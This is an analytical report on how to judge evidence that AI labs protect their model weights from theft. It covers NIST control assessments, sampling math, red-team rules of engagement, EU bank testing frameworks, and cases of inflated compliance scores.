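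Canada also ties the effort to a five-step scale, based mainly on how sensitive the system is, which leaves less room to choose a convenient level. NIST lets the organization choose the grades, or the customer if a contract covers the assessment. An insurer could therefore write "comprehensive depth and coverage for every control on access to weights" into a policy. This would still not fix the number of items assessed, because comprehensive coverage requires only a "sufficiently large sample", and NIST does not say how large that is.

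### Passing with a weak version of the control

NIST's announcement of Revision 5 describes the procedures as a "framework and starting point" that organizations and assessors can tailor (NIST). Some tailoring is unavoidable because the same catalog serves both a payroll office and a weapons laboratory. But tailoring also gives a lab several ways to satisfy a control while doing little to protect the weights.

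The easiest way for a lab to pass without protecting its weights well is to choose lenient values for the blanks in the controls, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. An assessor checks whether the lab has chosen a value and then whether it does what the value requires. The procedure doesn't require the assessor to judge whether the value is sensible. If a lab decides to review its users' privileges every three years, and does so, it satisfies the statement about reviews. But an employee who changed teams in the first month could keep needless access to the weights until the review, by which time the model may be obsolete.

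The same thing can happen with the blank for who may hold privileged accounts, the powerful accounts that administrators use. A lab could write "senior security engineers" or "all technical staff". Either answer is valid, and an assessor could mark the statement satisfied as long as nobody outside the named group has such an account.

Outsiders can prevent this by filling in the blanks themselves. The US government, a large customer, has filled in some of them through FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud services. FedRAMP's *Access Control* gives the current wording of each access control and any values the program has set. For authorizing access to security functions (AC-6(1)), FedRAMP requires providers to cover every function that isn't open to the public. But for reviewing privileges (AC-6(7)), it doesn't set how often reviews must happen or whose privileges they must cover, so a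 provider could meet the government's standard by reviewing privileges every three years and leaving out automated accounts.

A lab can also leave out controls that would help. Two-person approval, which the catalog calls dual authorization, is an obvious safeguard against unauthorized copying of weights, but none of FedRAMP's baselines includes it. A lab that adopted even the strictest baseline would have to add dual authorization itself, and an assessor working from the baseline alone would not notice if it were missing.

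The assessor also chooses the methods and objects. Each NIST procedure lists possible evidence under the words "select from", so an assessor who picks only the access policy and a conversation with one administrator has followed the instructions. *800-53a* bases the quality of an assessment more on the assessor's reasons for selecting the methods and objects than on the selection itself. This is sensible, but it only protects readers who can see those reasons.

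### Three ways to check who can read the weights

Suppose the lab counts 400 accounts that can read Model M's weights. Some belong to researchers and engineers, and others to automated jobs that train the model, evaluate it or back it up. The Model M claim excludes insiders, but these accounts still matter because an outside team that steals an employee's login gets whatever access the employee had. The least privilege control (AC-6) applies to all of them, since its wording, as FedRAMP reproduces it, covers both users and programs that act for users.

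An assessor would probably begin by reading the access policy, the records of past reviews and a list of accounts. Ross and Pillitteri suggest system-generated lists of users and their privileges, which are much better evidence than a spreadsheet that somebody updates by hand. The assessor could compare the list with personnel records to find accounts that belong to people who have left, or to a team that kept its access after moving to another project. The review records might show that managers had approved every account for two years without removing one, which would suggest they were approving accounts out of habit.

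Documents can't show how the storage system behaves when somebody opens the file. For example, an engineer might have given the whole research department permission to read a backup folder to get through a busy week, then forgotten to revoke it. The policy and the list of approved accounts would still look correct.

Interviews can reveal where people depart from the official procedure. For example, an assessor who asks an engineer what happens when a training run crashes at three in the morning might learn that the whole on-call team shares the password to one powerful account. Interviews are also the best way to find out who needs access. A researcher on the approved list may turn out to work only with summary statistics and never to have opened the weights.

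But people can only report what they know. An administrator who wrongly believes that the backup folder is closed will honestly say so, and the assessor will write it down. Someone who knows about an embarrassing shortcut may also not mention it, particularly with a manager in the room.

A test would find the backup folder quickly. The assessor could use an ordinary research account that isn't on the list of 400 to try to open a dummy file stored next to the weights in each of the six places. Other tests could check whether a running session keeps its access after the lab cancels the account, whether a job can read files that the person who started it can't, and whether the logs recorded all these attempts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also requires administrators to do their privileged work on dedicated, isolated machines, and it suggests penetration testing as one way to check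 those machines.

Tests can also miss an access rule that is too loose, because they check only whether the system follows the rule. If the lab has approved 400 accounts when only 60 people and programs need the weights, the test will pass even though all 400 can open the file. Tests also cover only the routes the assessor tried, on the day the assessor tried them.

The most useful evidence may come from comparing the results of the three methods. If the policy describes 60 people with access, the system lists 400 accounts, and an engineer mentions a shared account that appears in neither place, the assessor has learned that the lab doesn't know who can read its weights. Any one method alone could have led to a finding of "satisfied".

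### What a sample of 40 misses

Checking 400 accounts by hand takes time, so assessors often check a sample. Suppose 8 of the 400 are misconfigured and can read the weights from an ordinary laptop, instead of only through a guarded machine. The assessor picks 40 accounts at random and checks them carefully.

The first bad account has a 360 in 400 chance of being among the accounts the assessor didn't pick. If it is, the next one has a 359 in 399 chance, and so on for all eight:

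360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × … × 353/393 ≈ 0.43

So the assessor will miss all the bad accounts about 43 percent of the time, and will truthfully report that all 40 accounts in the sample were correct. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the assessor has to check at least 124 accounts, nearly a third of the total.

| Accounts checked | Chance of missing all 8 bad accounts | Chance of missing the bad account if there is only one | Bad accounts left, on average, if the lab fixes only those in the sample |
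|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43% | 90% | 7.2 |
| 80 | 16% | 80% | 6.4 |
| 124 | just under 5% | 69% | 5.5 |
| 200 | 0.4% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These figures are less reassuring here than they would be in many kinds of audit. An accountant who checks expense claims mostly wants to know whether errors are common, and may accept an error rate of 2 percent. A thief may need only one bad account and can search for it, whereas the assessor picked accounts at random.

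This makes even the larger sample weaker than it seems. If an assessor checks 124 accounts and finds nothing wrong, there are probably fewer than eight bad accounts, but there could easily be one or two. If there is one, a sample of 124 will miss it more than two-thirds of the time, and the assessor would have to check 381 accounts to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent.

Finding a bad account doesn't solve the problem either, unless the lab then checks all the others. Only about one in 14,000 samples of 124 accounts would contain all eight bad ones. A lab that repairs the two or three accounts named in the report and closes the finding will, on average, leave more than five bad accounts unrepaired.

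The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognizes every bad account in the sample. Shallow checks make a small sample even less reliable. If a quick look at the paperwork catches the fault only half the time, the chance that a sample of 40 turns up nothing rises from 43 percent to about 66 percent.

To take the weights through one bad account, a thief would still have to steal the login and get half a terabyte past the bandwidth cap. But the lab has several layers of protection because any one of them might fail, and if an assessment misses a flaw in one layer, everybody is relying on the rest without knowing it.

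Assessors can do better than a purely random sample by considering where faults are likely. Suppose all eight bad accounts are among 60 that belong to automated jobs, which tend to get less attention than people's accounts. If the assessor draws all 40 from that group, the chance of missing every bad account falls to about 1 in 20,000. If the assessor guesses wrong and draws all 40 from another group, they are certain to miss every bad account. This is a good reason to use the mix NIST recommends for focused coverage, which is a representative sample plus particular items that seem important.

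A lab rarely needs to sample for settings like these, because a script can compare the permissions of all 400 accounts with the rule in a few minutes. Sampling makes more sense for questions that require judgment, such as whether each person still needs access, because somebody has to talk to the person or their manager. Even a full check covers only the accounts on the list, so it would miss the shared account that the engineer mentioned.

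### Signs of a shallow assessment

Much of this is visible to a careful reader of the report, even one who can't visit the lab.

The verbs in an assessment report often show what the assessors did. NIST's guide uses "review" and "observe" for basic depth, "study" and "inspect" for focused depth, and "analyze" for comprehensive depth, though not every assessor follows this usage. "Reviewed the access policy and confirmed with the administrator that access follows least privilege" describes reading a document and talking to someone. An assessor who ran a test would write something like "Used an unapproved account to request a dummy file in all six locations; five refused and one allowed it." If a report on technical safeguards contains only sentences like the first, the assessors probably never tried to open anything.

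The statement "We checked a sample of accounts" is nearly useless unless it comes with the size of the sample, the number of accounts it was drawn from, and who chose it and how. With the two figures, anyone can repeat the calculation for 8 bad accounts in 400.

Another bad sign is a report that gives a result for each control but omits the values the lab chose for the blanks. "Privilege reviews: satisfied" could mean weekly reviews or one every three years. A single result for all of AC-6 also doesn't show which determination statements the assessors checked, or whether any of those statements required more than confirming that the lab had filled in a blank.

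Reports often rely on other people's assessments, for example of a cloud provider's data center or a shared login service. This is acceptable if the report gives the date and scope of the earlier work and describes how the assessors confirmed that the weight systems use that service. If the report only cites the provider's certificate, that suggests the assessors didn't confirm this.

A regulator or insurer who sees these signs in a summary should ask for the assessment plan, which sets out the methods, depth and coverage for each control, and ask why the assessors chose them. If the lab can't produce a plan with these details, the assessors probably didn't decide them in advance.

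A report that lists no defects should make a reader more suspicious. A large research cluster changes every week, and a thorough check of hundreds of determination statements would almost certainly find something wrong. The lab may have fixed every defect before the final version, in which case it can show the draft findings and the dates of the repairs. Otherwise, the assessors most likely didn't check thoroughly.

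## Testing the defenses by attacking them

A control assessment examines safeguards one at a time, but a thief would look for faults to combine. Suppose assessors find three defects in the systems around Model M: a research team shares a password, too many accounts can read a backup folder, and an old server can bypass the bandwidth cap on outgoing data. The lab might call each defect minor and spread the repairs over three months, but the three together could be enough for a thief to copy the weights.

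The most direct way to test whether a lab protects its model weights is to have skilled people try to steal them, with the lab's permission and within agreed limits. If they succeed, the lab can hardly dispute that the weights can be stolen that way. If they fail, readers need to know who tried, how long they had and what the lab forbade to judge how much the failure means.

### Attack-based testing in the NIST catalog

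The relevant control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is CA-8, penetration testing. It is a single sentence that requires an organization to conduct penetration tests, with two blanks for the organization to fill in: how often to test, and which systems or components. A lab could choose to test only its public website, every three years.

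CA-8 also requires only that the lab run the tests. Repairs fall under other controls, so a lab whose testers reached the weights every year could still satisfy this one. An outsider who reads "CA-8: satisfied" learns that the tests took place on schedule, but not who ran them or what they attacked.

NIST's discussion of the control is more demanding, saying that testers should have proven technical skills and go beyond automated scanning. In the standard method, they study the system with full knowledge of how it works, list its likely weaknesses, and then try to exploit them. Before they begin, all parties agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do. NIST wants these rules to reflect the tools and methods that real adversaries would probably use. The test can then show how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints" of time, resources and skill,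 so a report can support a conclusion about resistance only if it states those constraints.

NIST defines three optional enhancements that strengthen the control. CA-8(1) requires testers with no conflict of interest in how the system is built or run. CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises, which simulate an adversary's attempt to compromise the organization. CA-8(3) adds announced or unannounced attempts to get past a building's physical entry points. Physical tests matter for weights because half a terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

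According to Open Security Architecture, a third-party reference site, NIST's high baseline, its strictest, includes independent testers, but no NIST baseline includes red-team exercises. A lab could therefore truthfully claim to meet the high baseline without ever having run a red-team exercise. FedRAMP includes these exercises at both its moderate and high levels, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, a vendor's summary.

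According to the same summary, SP 800-53A's own guidance on penetration testing is in an appendix. Assessors who check CA-8 in the ordinary way confirm that the lab runs penetration tests, but don't have to run any themselves. They can often confirm this by reading the lab's reports.

### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and purple teams

People use "security testing" for several activities that produce quite different evidence.

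A vulnerability scan is the cheapest test. A program compares the software and settings on each machine with a list of known flaws, and it can cover thousands of machines overnight. It will find a server that has missed an update. It probably won't find an open backup folder, because the permissions look normal unless you know the folder holds weights. A scan also can't show whether a thief could combine several small flaws to steal the weights.

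In a penetration test, people try to exploit the flaws in a defined system to learn which flaws matter and how far an intruder could get. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks, says that such tests often examine "a single system or environment in isolation". According to NIST, the tests may also take place mainly in a laboratory. For an AI lab, attacking a replica of the storage cluster is safer than attacking the real one, which might be in the middle of an expensive training run. But the replica won't contain forgotten permissions like the one on the backup folder.

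A red-team exercise imitates a particular adversary and attacks the whole organization, including its staff and procedures. The defenders usually don't know about it, so it also shows whether anyone notices an intruder and how they respond. Its weakness is coverage, because testers who find a good route in the first week will follow it and may never try the others. A penetration test of the storage cluster would probably produce a more complete list of that cluster's faults.

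Attackers and defenders can also work together, which security specialists call purple-teaming. The testers carry out a step, the defenders check whether their tools recorded it, and both sides discuss how to catch it next time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security experts, argues that purple-teaming produces richer findings than separate teams do, because defenders can adapt immediately. It is a very good way to improve a lab's defenses, but it gives an insurer weaker evidence, because defenders who know an attack is under way can't show whether they would have noticed it on their own.

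### The rules that decide what a result is worth

The ten attackers in the Model M claim have six months, or about 260 person-weeks. If the lab hires three testers for four weeks, it gets 12 person-weeks. The testers may be better than the attackers, but they would have to be more than twenty times as productive to make up the difference.

A lab can partly make up for the testers' limited time by giving them a head start. Testers who begin on the public internet may spend the whole month trying to get in and never test the inner defenses. If the lab gives them an ordinary research account on the first day, they can begin where a thief would be after stealing an employee's login. The test then shows only whether someone with that account could reach the weights, not how hard it would be to get the account.

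The EU's rules for banks also allow the testers to receive help during the test, called a leg-up. If the testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, the few insiders who know about the test can give them information or access to let them try the next stage. A leg-up may be justified because a real attacker would have had more time. But the report has to mention it, because reaching the weights without help indicates weaker security than reaching them after being let past the login service.

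Every test also forbids some actions. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) tells the large banks that the ECB supervises to agree with their testers on a list of prohibited actions, such as bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, and endangering critical services. A responsible lab would forbid these too, but criminals and spies might do them. The Model M claim already excludes help from insiders, so a ban on bribing them does not weaken the test as evidence for that claim. A lab that claimed the whole of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, would need to test that threat in some other way, for example by giving the testers the same access that a bribed engineer would have.

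The lab also has to decide who knows about the test. Security staff who expect an attack will be more watchful than usual, so the European Commission requires banks to keep such tests secret from all but a small group inside the bank. That group is needed to stop the test if it threatens to damage something and to keep the defenders from treating it as a real emergency.

### Choosing something harmless to steal

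Testers need to show that they could have stolen the weights, but the test itself shouldn't put the weights at risk. A marker file of random data is a good target if the lab stores it exactly as it stores the real file, with the same permissions, encryption and logging. Stealing a marker that has weaker protection than the weights proves little, as does failing to steal one that has stronger protection or its own alarm. The lab should put a marker in each of the six places that hold Model M.

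The marker may be too large for testers to remove in the time they have, even if a thief could steal the weights. The Model M claim fails if testers get out the marker, a dummy file of half a terabyte, the size of the compressed weights. Suppose the cap of 250 kilobits per second actually lets through 500. A thief could then send out the whole file in about 93 days, leaving roughly three of the six months for breaking in. Testers with twelve weeks, or 84 days, would run out of time even if they reached the file on the first morning. The lab would truthfully report that nobody had managed to remove the marker, even though the cap was faulty.

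The lab should therefore change the condition. The rules could require separate records of whether the testers reached the marker, whether they could read it, and how fast they could send parts of it out. The claim would then fail if the testers kept up a rate fast enough for the real attacker to finish within six months.

Recording the stages separately also shows whether the testers failed because a safeguard blocked them, the defenders caught them, or they ran out of time. The lab could reasonably take credit in the first two cases. If the testers were still making progress when their contract ended, the lab needs a longer test.

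### Proposed specifications for AI labs

Nobody has yet written a standard that tells AI labs how to settle these questions. Gekker and colleagues call for one and outline what it should contain. For each class of attacker, from OC3 to OC5 on RAND's scale, it would state how many person-years of expert work the lab must pay for, the operating budget, the skills the team needs and the tactics the team may use. Vague guidance, they argue, would let a lab underfund the exercise or restrict it heavily and still claim to comply.

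According to Gekker and colleagues, labs can generally buy red-teaming that simulates OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though it is often expensive. They write that "no commercial service can fully simulate highly-resourced nation-states". They offer no test data for this, but it is plausible, because RAND's OC5 attacker has 1,000 experts and no security firm could offer a lab anything comparable. A clean result from even an excellent commercial team is therefore weak evidence that a lab could withstand an OC5 attack.

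The agenda's partial solution is to start the testers much further inside the lab's defenses. A team standing in for an OC5 attacker might get an insider's login, access to the building, full knowledge of the system's design, and the network access an attacker could gain through a previously unknown software flaw. This lets a small team test the last few barriers as if a state had already broken through the others. The test still depends on guessing correctly what the state could do. This is one reason the agenda also proposes tests run by governments, which can draw on intelligence about real attackers.

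The specifications would also cover what happens after the test. Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, two weeks to fix urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest to check that each fix works. A lab's own policies or a regulator would have to enforce these deadlines. Gekker and colleagues also want rules for weaknesses that the testers noticed but could not exploit, since another team might be able to, and criteria for deciding when a patch isn't enough. For example, if testers got in through the open backup folder, the lab could pass a retest of that route by closing the folder. But if any engineer can still open a folder to the whole department, another one will probably be left open before long.

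Ordinary red teams may overlook model checkpoints or the servers that run the model for customers. They may also not consider whether an intruder could work faster by taking over the lab's internal AI tools. A red team for an AI lab therefore needs people who know both these systems and conventional security.

Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI labs and governments. The paper discloses this and says that several recommendations, including this one, could expand Irregular's market. RAND's reviewers saw the disclosure before they judged the paper. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about how much testing a lab should buy. It casts less doubt on the statement about OC5, since a security firm gains little by admitting that its industry can't provide something.

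The experts who ranked the agenda's priorities placed these specifications second for cost-effectiveness, a measure that combines importance, difficulty and how much others are already doing. The specifications did not make the top ten for importance alone, so the experts seem to have seen them as a fairly easy improvement that few people were working on.

### How the EU tests its banks

In Europe, public authorities already supervise realistic test attacks on private companies. The ECB published its framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law in force for financial companies since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for many of the largest banks, insurers, payment companies and exchanges. DORA calls these red-team exercises threat-led penetration tests. The ECB runs the program for the banks it supervises directly, which must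 undergo a test at least every three years unless the ECB sets a different interval.

A small control team inside the bank manages each test and keeps it secret, including from the bank's ordinary defenders, the blue team. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and the testers turn its findings into a plan of attack. At least one test manager from the authority follows every stage and approves the important documents. The bank hires the testers, but it cannot sign the contract if the authority thinks they fall short of the requirements. If the ECB supervises the bank directly, the testers must come from outside the bank.

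The process starts with a letter from the authority. Within six months, the bank must submit a document in which it lists all its critical functions and justifies each one it wants to leave out of the test. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, at most one of which may be based on something other than a known threat. The attack on the live systems lasts at least twelve weeks, and the testers report their progress weekly.

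When the attack ends, the bank tells its defenders what happened. The two sides write separate reports, replay the attack step by step, and do a purple-team exercise on the weaknesses it revealed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows joint work during the attack only as a last resort and with the test manager's agreement.

The supervisor receives reports on which targets the testers did and didn't reach, the routes they tried, the help they received, what the defenders detected, and the underlying causes of each successful attack. The bank also submits a repair plan that lists the people responsible and the expected completion dates. The authority may ask the bank to leave sensitive details out of the reports, presumably because a record of the bank's weaknesses would be worth stealing.

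At the end of the test, the authority gives the bank an attestation, a formal statement that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) includes the dates, the functions in scope, any functions the testers didn't get to, and the number of days the attack lasted. It has no space for the result, so a bank whose testers reached every target can get the same attestation as one whose testers reached none.

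This makes sense for banks, because the ECB wants them to learn from the test and its supervisors see the findings anyway. Banks also have little reason to make the test easy just to get the attestation. But if an AI lab showed a customer a similar attestation, the customer would learn only that a proper test had taken place.

A regulator could copy much of this for AI labs. The most useful parts are probably the secrecy, the official who follows the whole test, and the duty to explain every exclusion. A bank can lose its attestation if secrecy is breached, and the ECB can make a bank repeat a test that didn't follow the rules. Under similar rules, a lab would have to list all six places that hold Model M and explain why it left any of them out of the test.

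Other parts would need changing:

- The minimum team is a manager and two testers. Over twelve weeks they do 36 weeks of work between them, about a seventh of what the attacker in the Model M claim could do.
- A bank that used all the time the rules allow, and ran the shortest permitted attack, would take about 14 months from the first letter to the repair plan, not counting the authority's own reviews. A lab could replace its best model in that time, and several times over in the three years between tests.
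- The repair plan can arrive more than four months after the attack ends. The ECB does tell the control team to pass on immediately anything that puts the bank in imminent danger. But the Commission's rules set no deadline for the repairs themselves and do not require a retest, both of which Gekker and colleagues want for AI labs.
- The scenarios must include threats to the availability and accuracy of a bank's data as well as to its confidentiality. A test about stolen weights could devote every scenario to confidentiality.

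### What labs disclose about such tests

When AI companies write about red-teaming, they often mean trying to get a model to give dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. These tests matter for other reasons, but they don't test the security of the computers that store the weights. A model could refuse every dangerous request while its weights sat in a folder that the whole company could open. A red-team exercise tests the lab's security if the testers were trying to get a file, a login or access to a building, rather than an answer from the model.

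Gekker and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that labs pay for security tests. In its disclosure, Irregular says it sells red-teaming, security assessment and auditing to frontier labs and governments, but it doesn't name the labs or say how much of this work involves attacking their infrastructure. The paper's chapter on red-teaming criticizes organizations for underfunding their testers, restricting what they may do and failing to make sure flaws are fixed, but gives no results from any particular lab.

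A lab could publish useful test results without showing attackers where to look. It could report the class of attacker the testers imitated, how many person-weeks they spent, what access they started with, how many places were in scope out of the total, and how far they got. It could also report how long the defenders took to notice them and how many serious findings were still open after a month. If a lab says only that "outside experts regularly test our systems", readers can't judge the tests.

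### How to arrange a clean result

A lab can get a favorable report without lying or hiring bad testers by writing test rules that make the theft of the weights very unlikely. Both sets of rules below could lead to the reported finding that "an independent red team failed to obtain the weights of Model M".

| | Rules that give the testers a fair chance | Rules that almost guarantee a clean result |
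|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The ten-person team in the claim, with a head start in place of any missing time | "An external attacker" |
| Systems in scope | All six places, and the shared services that lead to them | The main storage cluster |
| Starting access | An ordinary research account | None |
| Who knows | A small control team | The whole security department, with dates |
| Target | Markers in all six places, with each stage recorded | One full-size file, removed within four weeks |
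| If defenders notice | Record it, then let the testers continue from there | End the test |
| After repairs | The testers try the same routes again | The lab reports that it has fixed the problems |

The rule that testers must remove a full-size file may be the hardest flaw to spot, because it sounds strict. Sending half a terabyte out in four weeks requires about 1.65 megabits per second. Any working cap below that speed would stop the testers, even if it were six times as high as the one the lab promised.

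A lab may have good reasons for narrow rules of engagement, such as protecting a training run or testing a new cluster before connecting it to anything else. The problem starts when the lab uses the result to support a broader claim. A reader can check for this by comparing the claim with the rules and looking for anything it covers that they exclude, such as five of the six places.

The rules may also change during the test. Suppose the testers discover that the login service gives them access to the backups, and the lab then declares the login service out of scope. The final rules would not show that it had ever been in scope. To address this, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) has testers report every deviation from the approved plan and any allowance the bank made for them. An outsider should ask an AI lab for both the original and final rules.

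A lab can also get a clean result in ways that the test's rules don't reveal. If it knows the dates, it could tighten its settings the week before and loosen them afterward. Comparing its records of configuration changes with the test dates would reveal this, if the lab allows the comparison. It could also commission four tests in a year and show its insurer only the best one. The insurer can guard against that by asking for a list of every test the lab started that year, including any it stopped early.

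## How well each kind of result tracks real resistance to theft

How much a test result should change an insurer's view of a lab depends on how much more likely the result is if the weights are safe than if they aren't. If almost every lab passes a check, including labs whose weights a thief could steal, the insurer learns very little from a pass, however hard the assessors worked.

### What a pass is worth

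Every figure in this example is invented. An insurer has 200 applicants. Half are strong labs, which would probably stop the attacker named in their claim, and half are weak labs, which would not. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it starts with even odds that any given lab is strong.

In a control assessment, 90 of the strong labs and 70 of the weak ones pass. Those weak labs pass because most of their safeguards work and the assessors didn't check the one that doesn't. Of the 160 labs that pass, 90 are strong, so a pass raises the insurer's confidence that a lab is strong from 50 to 56 percent. A red team separates the groups better. It fails to get the weights from 95 strong labs and 40 weak ones, so a failed attempt raises the insurer's confidence from 50 to 70 percent.

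| Result | Strong labs with this result (of 100) | Weak labs with this result (of 100) | Confidence that the lab is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a review of documents only | 98 | 90 | 52% |
| Passes a control assessment that includes tests | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Red team fails to get the weights | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| Passes the control assessment, and the red team fails | 85.5 | 28 | 75% |
| Red team fails, but the real attacker is far more capable | 95 | 90 | 51% |
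| Red team gets the weights | 5 | 60 | 8% |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how much a result changes the odds. For a red team's failure it is 95 to 40, or about 2.4, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 2.4 to 1. If the assessors and the red team make their mistakes independently, the insurer can multiply the two ratios (1.29 × 2.38 ≈ 3.05), which gives a probability of 75 percent.

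The control assessment and the red team may well make the same mistakes. If the lab's inventory leaves out a backup, both will probably miss it. In the worst case, every weak lab that holds off the red team also passes the assessment. The insurer has then paid for both checks but learned no more than it would have from the red team alone, and its confidence in the lab is just under 70 percent.

The starting odds matter as much as the tests. An insurer who thinks only one lab in five could stop the attacker would put the lab's chance of doing so at 43 percent after both favorable results, and should still consider the lab more likely to fail than to succeed.

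The 51 percent figure comes from using the same red team to test a more ambitious claim, that a lab can stop a state's intelligence service. A lab that could stop hired testers but not the intelligence service now counts as weak. Nearly all weak labs pass the test, so passing is very little evidence that a lab could stop the service.

A red team that gets the weights changes the insurer's confidence much more than one that fails. Its success lowers the insurer's confidence that the lab's security is strong to 8 percent rather than zero, because a strong lab might still lose to a team that was lucky or had more help than a real attacker would get.

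Good tests can become weak evidence when a lab chooses which results to show. If a weak lab commissions four such tests, each with an independent 40 percent chance of a clean result, it has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one clean report. Almost every strong lab that commissions four will get one too. An insurer that sees only the best of the four should raise its confidence that the lab is strong to 53 percent, rather than 70.

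### A score of 104 that should have been −142

No one can sort real organizations into strong and weak so neatly. But real cases show how weak organizations get good results, and the value of a pass depends mostly on how often weak organizations pass.

In January 2021 the US defense contractor MORSECORP reported to the Pentagon a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110, for how fully it had implemented the security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company admitted these facts in a settlement over its Army and Air Force contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) adds that the outside audit found 78 percent of the required measures missing.

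The two scores differ by 246 points on a scale that spans 313. The gap is unlikely to reflect a collapse in the company's security during the 18 months between the scores, because MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It also had no consolidated plan describing each system's boundaries and how the system met the requirements until January 2021, the month it submitted its score, so it probably did not score its systems with much care.

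MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the Pentagon's records for 11 months after the consultant's warning, and corrected it only after the government subpoenaed the company. During those months, a much better assessment existed, but the Pentagon didn't have it. An outsider dealing with an AI lab should ask for every recent assessment, including those the lab commissioned for its own use.

This case shows that a company can report a nearly perfect score while an outsider using the same scale finds most of the safeguards missing. Unless a lab risks something by lying, a weak lab can report a high score as easily as a strong one. The case came to light because a whistleblower sued, so it can't show how often companies inflate their scores. It also doesn't show that the lower score predicted a theft, since, as Foley & Lardner point out, the settlement doesn't indicate that anyone broke in.

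Companies that sell to the US government risk having to pay if they are accused of not meeting security standards. In February 2025 the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net agreed to pay $11,253,400 over allegations that they had not complied with SP 800-53, the catalog that AI labs cite. They denied the allegations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the payment is poor evidence about their controls. But the threat of such a payment should make some companies with weak security more careful about what they claim, which makes those claims slightly more believable.

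Outside assessors help less if staff mislead them. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a government contractor with falsely claiming that required controls were in place and with hiding deficiencies from an audit, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). An indictment is only an accusation, but any assessment based on documents and interviews is vulnerable to this kind of deception, which is a good reason to test some safeguards directly.

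### Reports with nothing behind them

The 90 and 70 in the invented example assume that assessors did some checking. Sometimes nobody has.

The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that the agency had received letters falsely stating that a company's data center had a Tier IV certification, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security (SEC OIG, 2026). Five years later, the company's chief executive had an employee send the SEC an updated letter containing more misrepresentations.

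According to the Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, a grand jury charged the executive with fraud and false statements. In January 2026 the case led to a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off as long as the defendant meets conditions that include $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty. If a regulator with its own investigators can hold a false certificate for years, an insurer or customer should not assume it would do better. It should contact the issuer directly to find out whether the issuer is a real organization that inspects data centers.

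A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Business customers in the US routinely ask for them. Delve, a startup, sells software and services that help companies obtain these reports. DeepDelver (2026), writing anonymously on behalf of several of the startup's customers, alleges in *Delve* that it supplied ready-made evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and drafted the auditors' conclusions itself. One customer's public security page was supposedly complete before the customer had done any work, and it listed a penetration test although the customer had only run a vulnerability scan.

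Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports a further allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve's founders deny all this. They call the posts a smear campaign based on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT.

The allegations are unproven. Similar wording would not settle the matter, since auditors reuse standard paragraphs, but identical test results from companies with different staff and software would be much harder to explain. DeepDelver also says that Delve reassured worried customers by telling them it had never failed an audit. If true, that record was a reason for concern, because when every applicant passes, a pass doesn't change the odds that a company is secure.

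An outsider can therefore learn something from an assessor's record before reading any of its reports. If a firm has assessed 300 companies and failed none, its passes deserve as much suspicion as a report that lists no defects.

### What government attackers found

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises and publishes detailed accounts of some of them. The organizations tested aren't AI labs, but the accounts show how a test result can make an organization look more or less secure than it is.

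In 2022, a CISA team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure organization at the organization's request (CISA, 2023). CISA described the organization as having a "mature cyber posture". It ran regular penetration tests and acted on the findings, and the team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses. So the team sent tailored emails to seven employees, two of whom ran the team's file. After a second round of emails, the team took over the server that controls logins and moved between sites without anyone noticing.

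The team then tried to get caught by carrying out 13 conspicuous actions. The defenders didn't react to ten of them, including the transfer of a gigabyte of fake sensitive data out of the network.

Yet the team never got into either of its two target systems. At one, a request for a second login code stopped it. At the other, it ran out of time, though CISA considered its plan viable. The team had moved freely through the network for months and might have succeeded with a little more time. A lab in this position could still truthfully announce that a government red team had failed to reach its most sensitive systems, and an insurer who used the table would raise its confidence to 70 percent. The bare result of a red-team exercise can leave out most of what the testers learned.

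In 2023, CISA tested a large federal agency, the kind of organization for which NIST wrote its procedures, by attacking it without warning. The exercise lasted about eight months, including three that the team spent working with the defenders. The team got in through a web server that lacked a patch for a known flaw. It promptly told its contacts at the agency, who took more than two weeks to install the patch. The team also got into a separate part of the network by email and found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of those passwords were more than eight years old, and one belonged to an account with control over the wider network.

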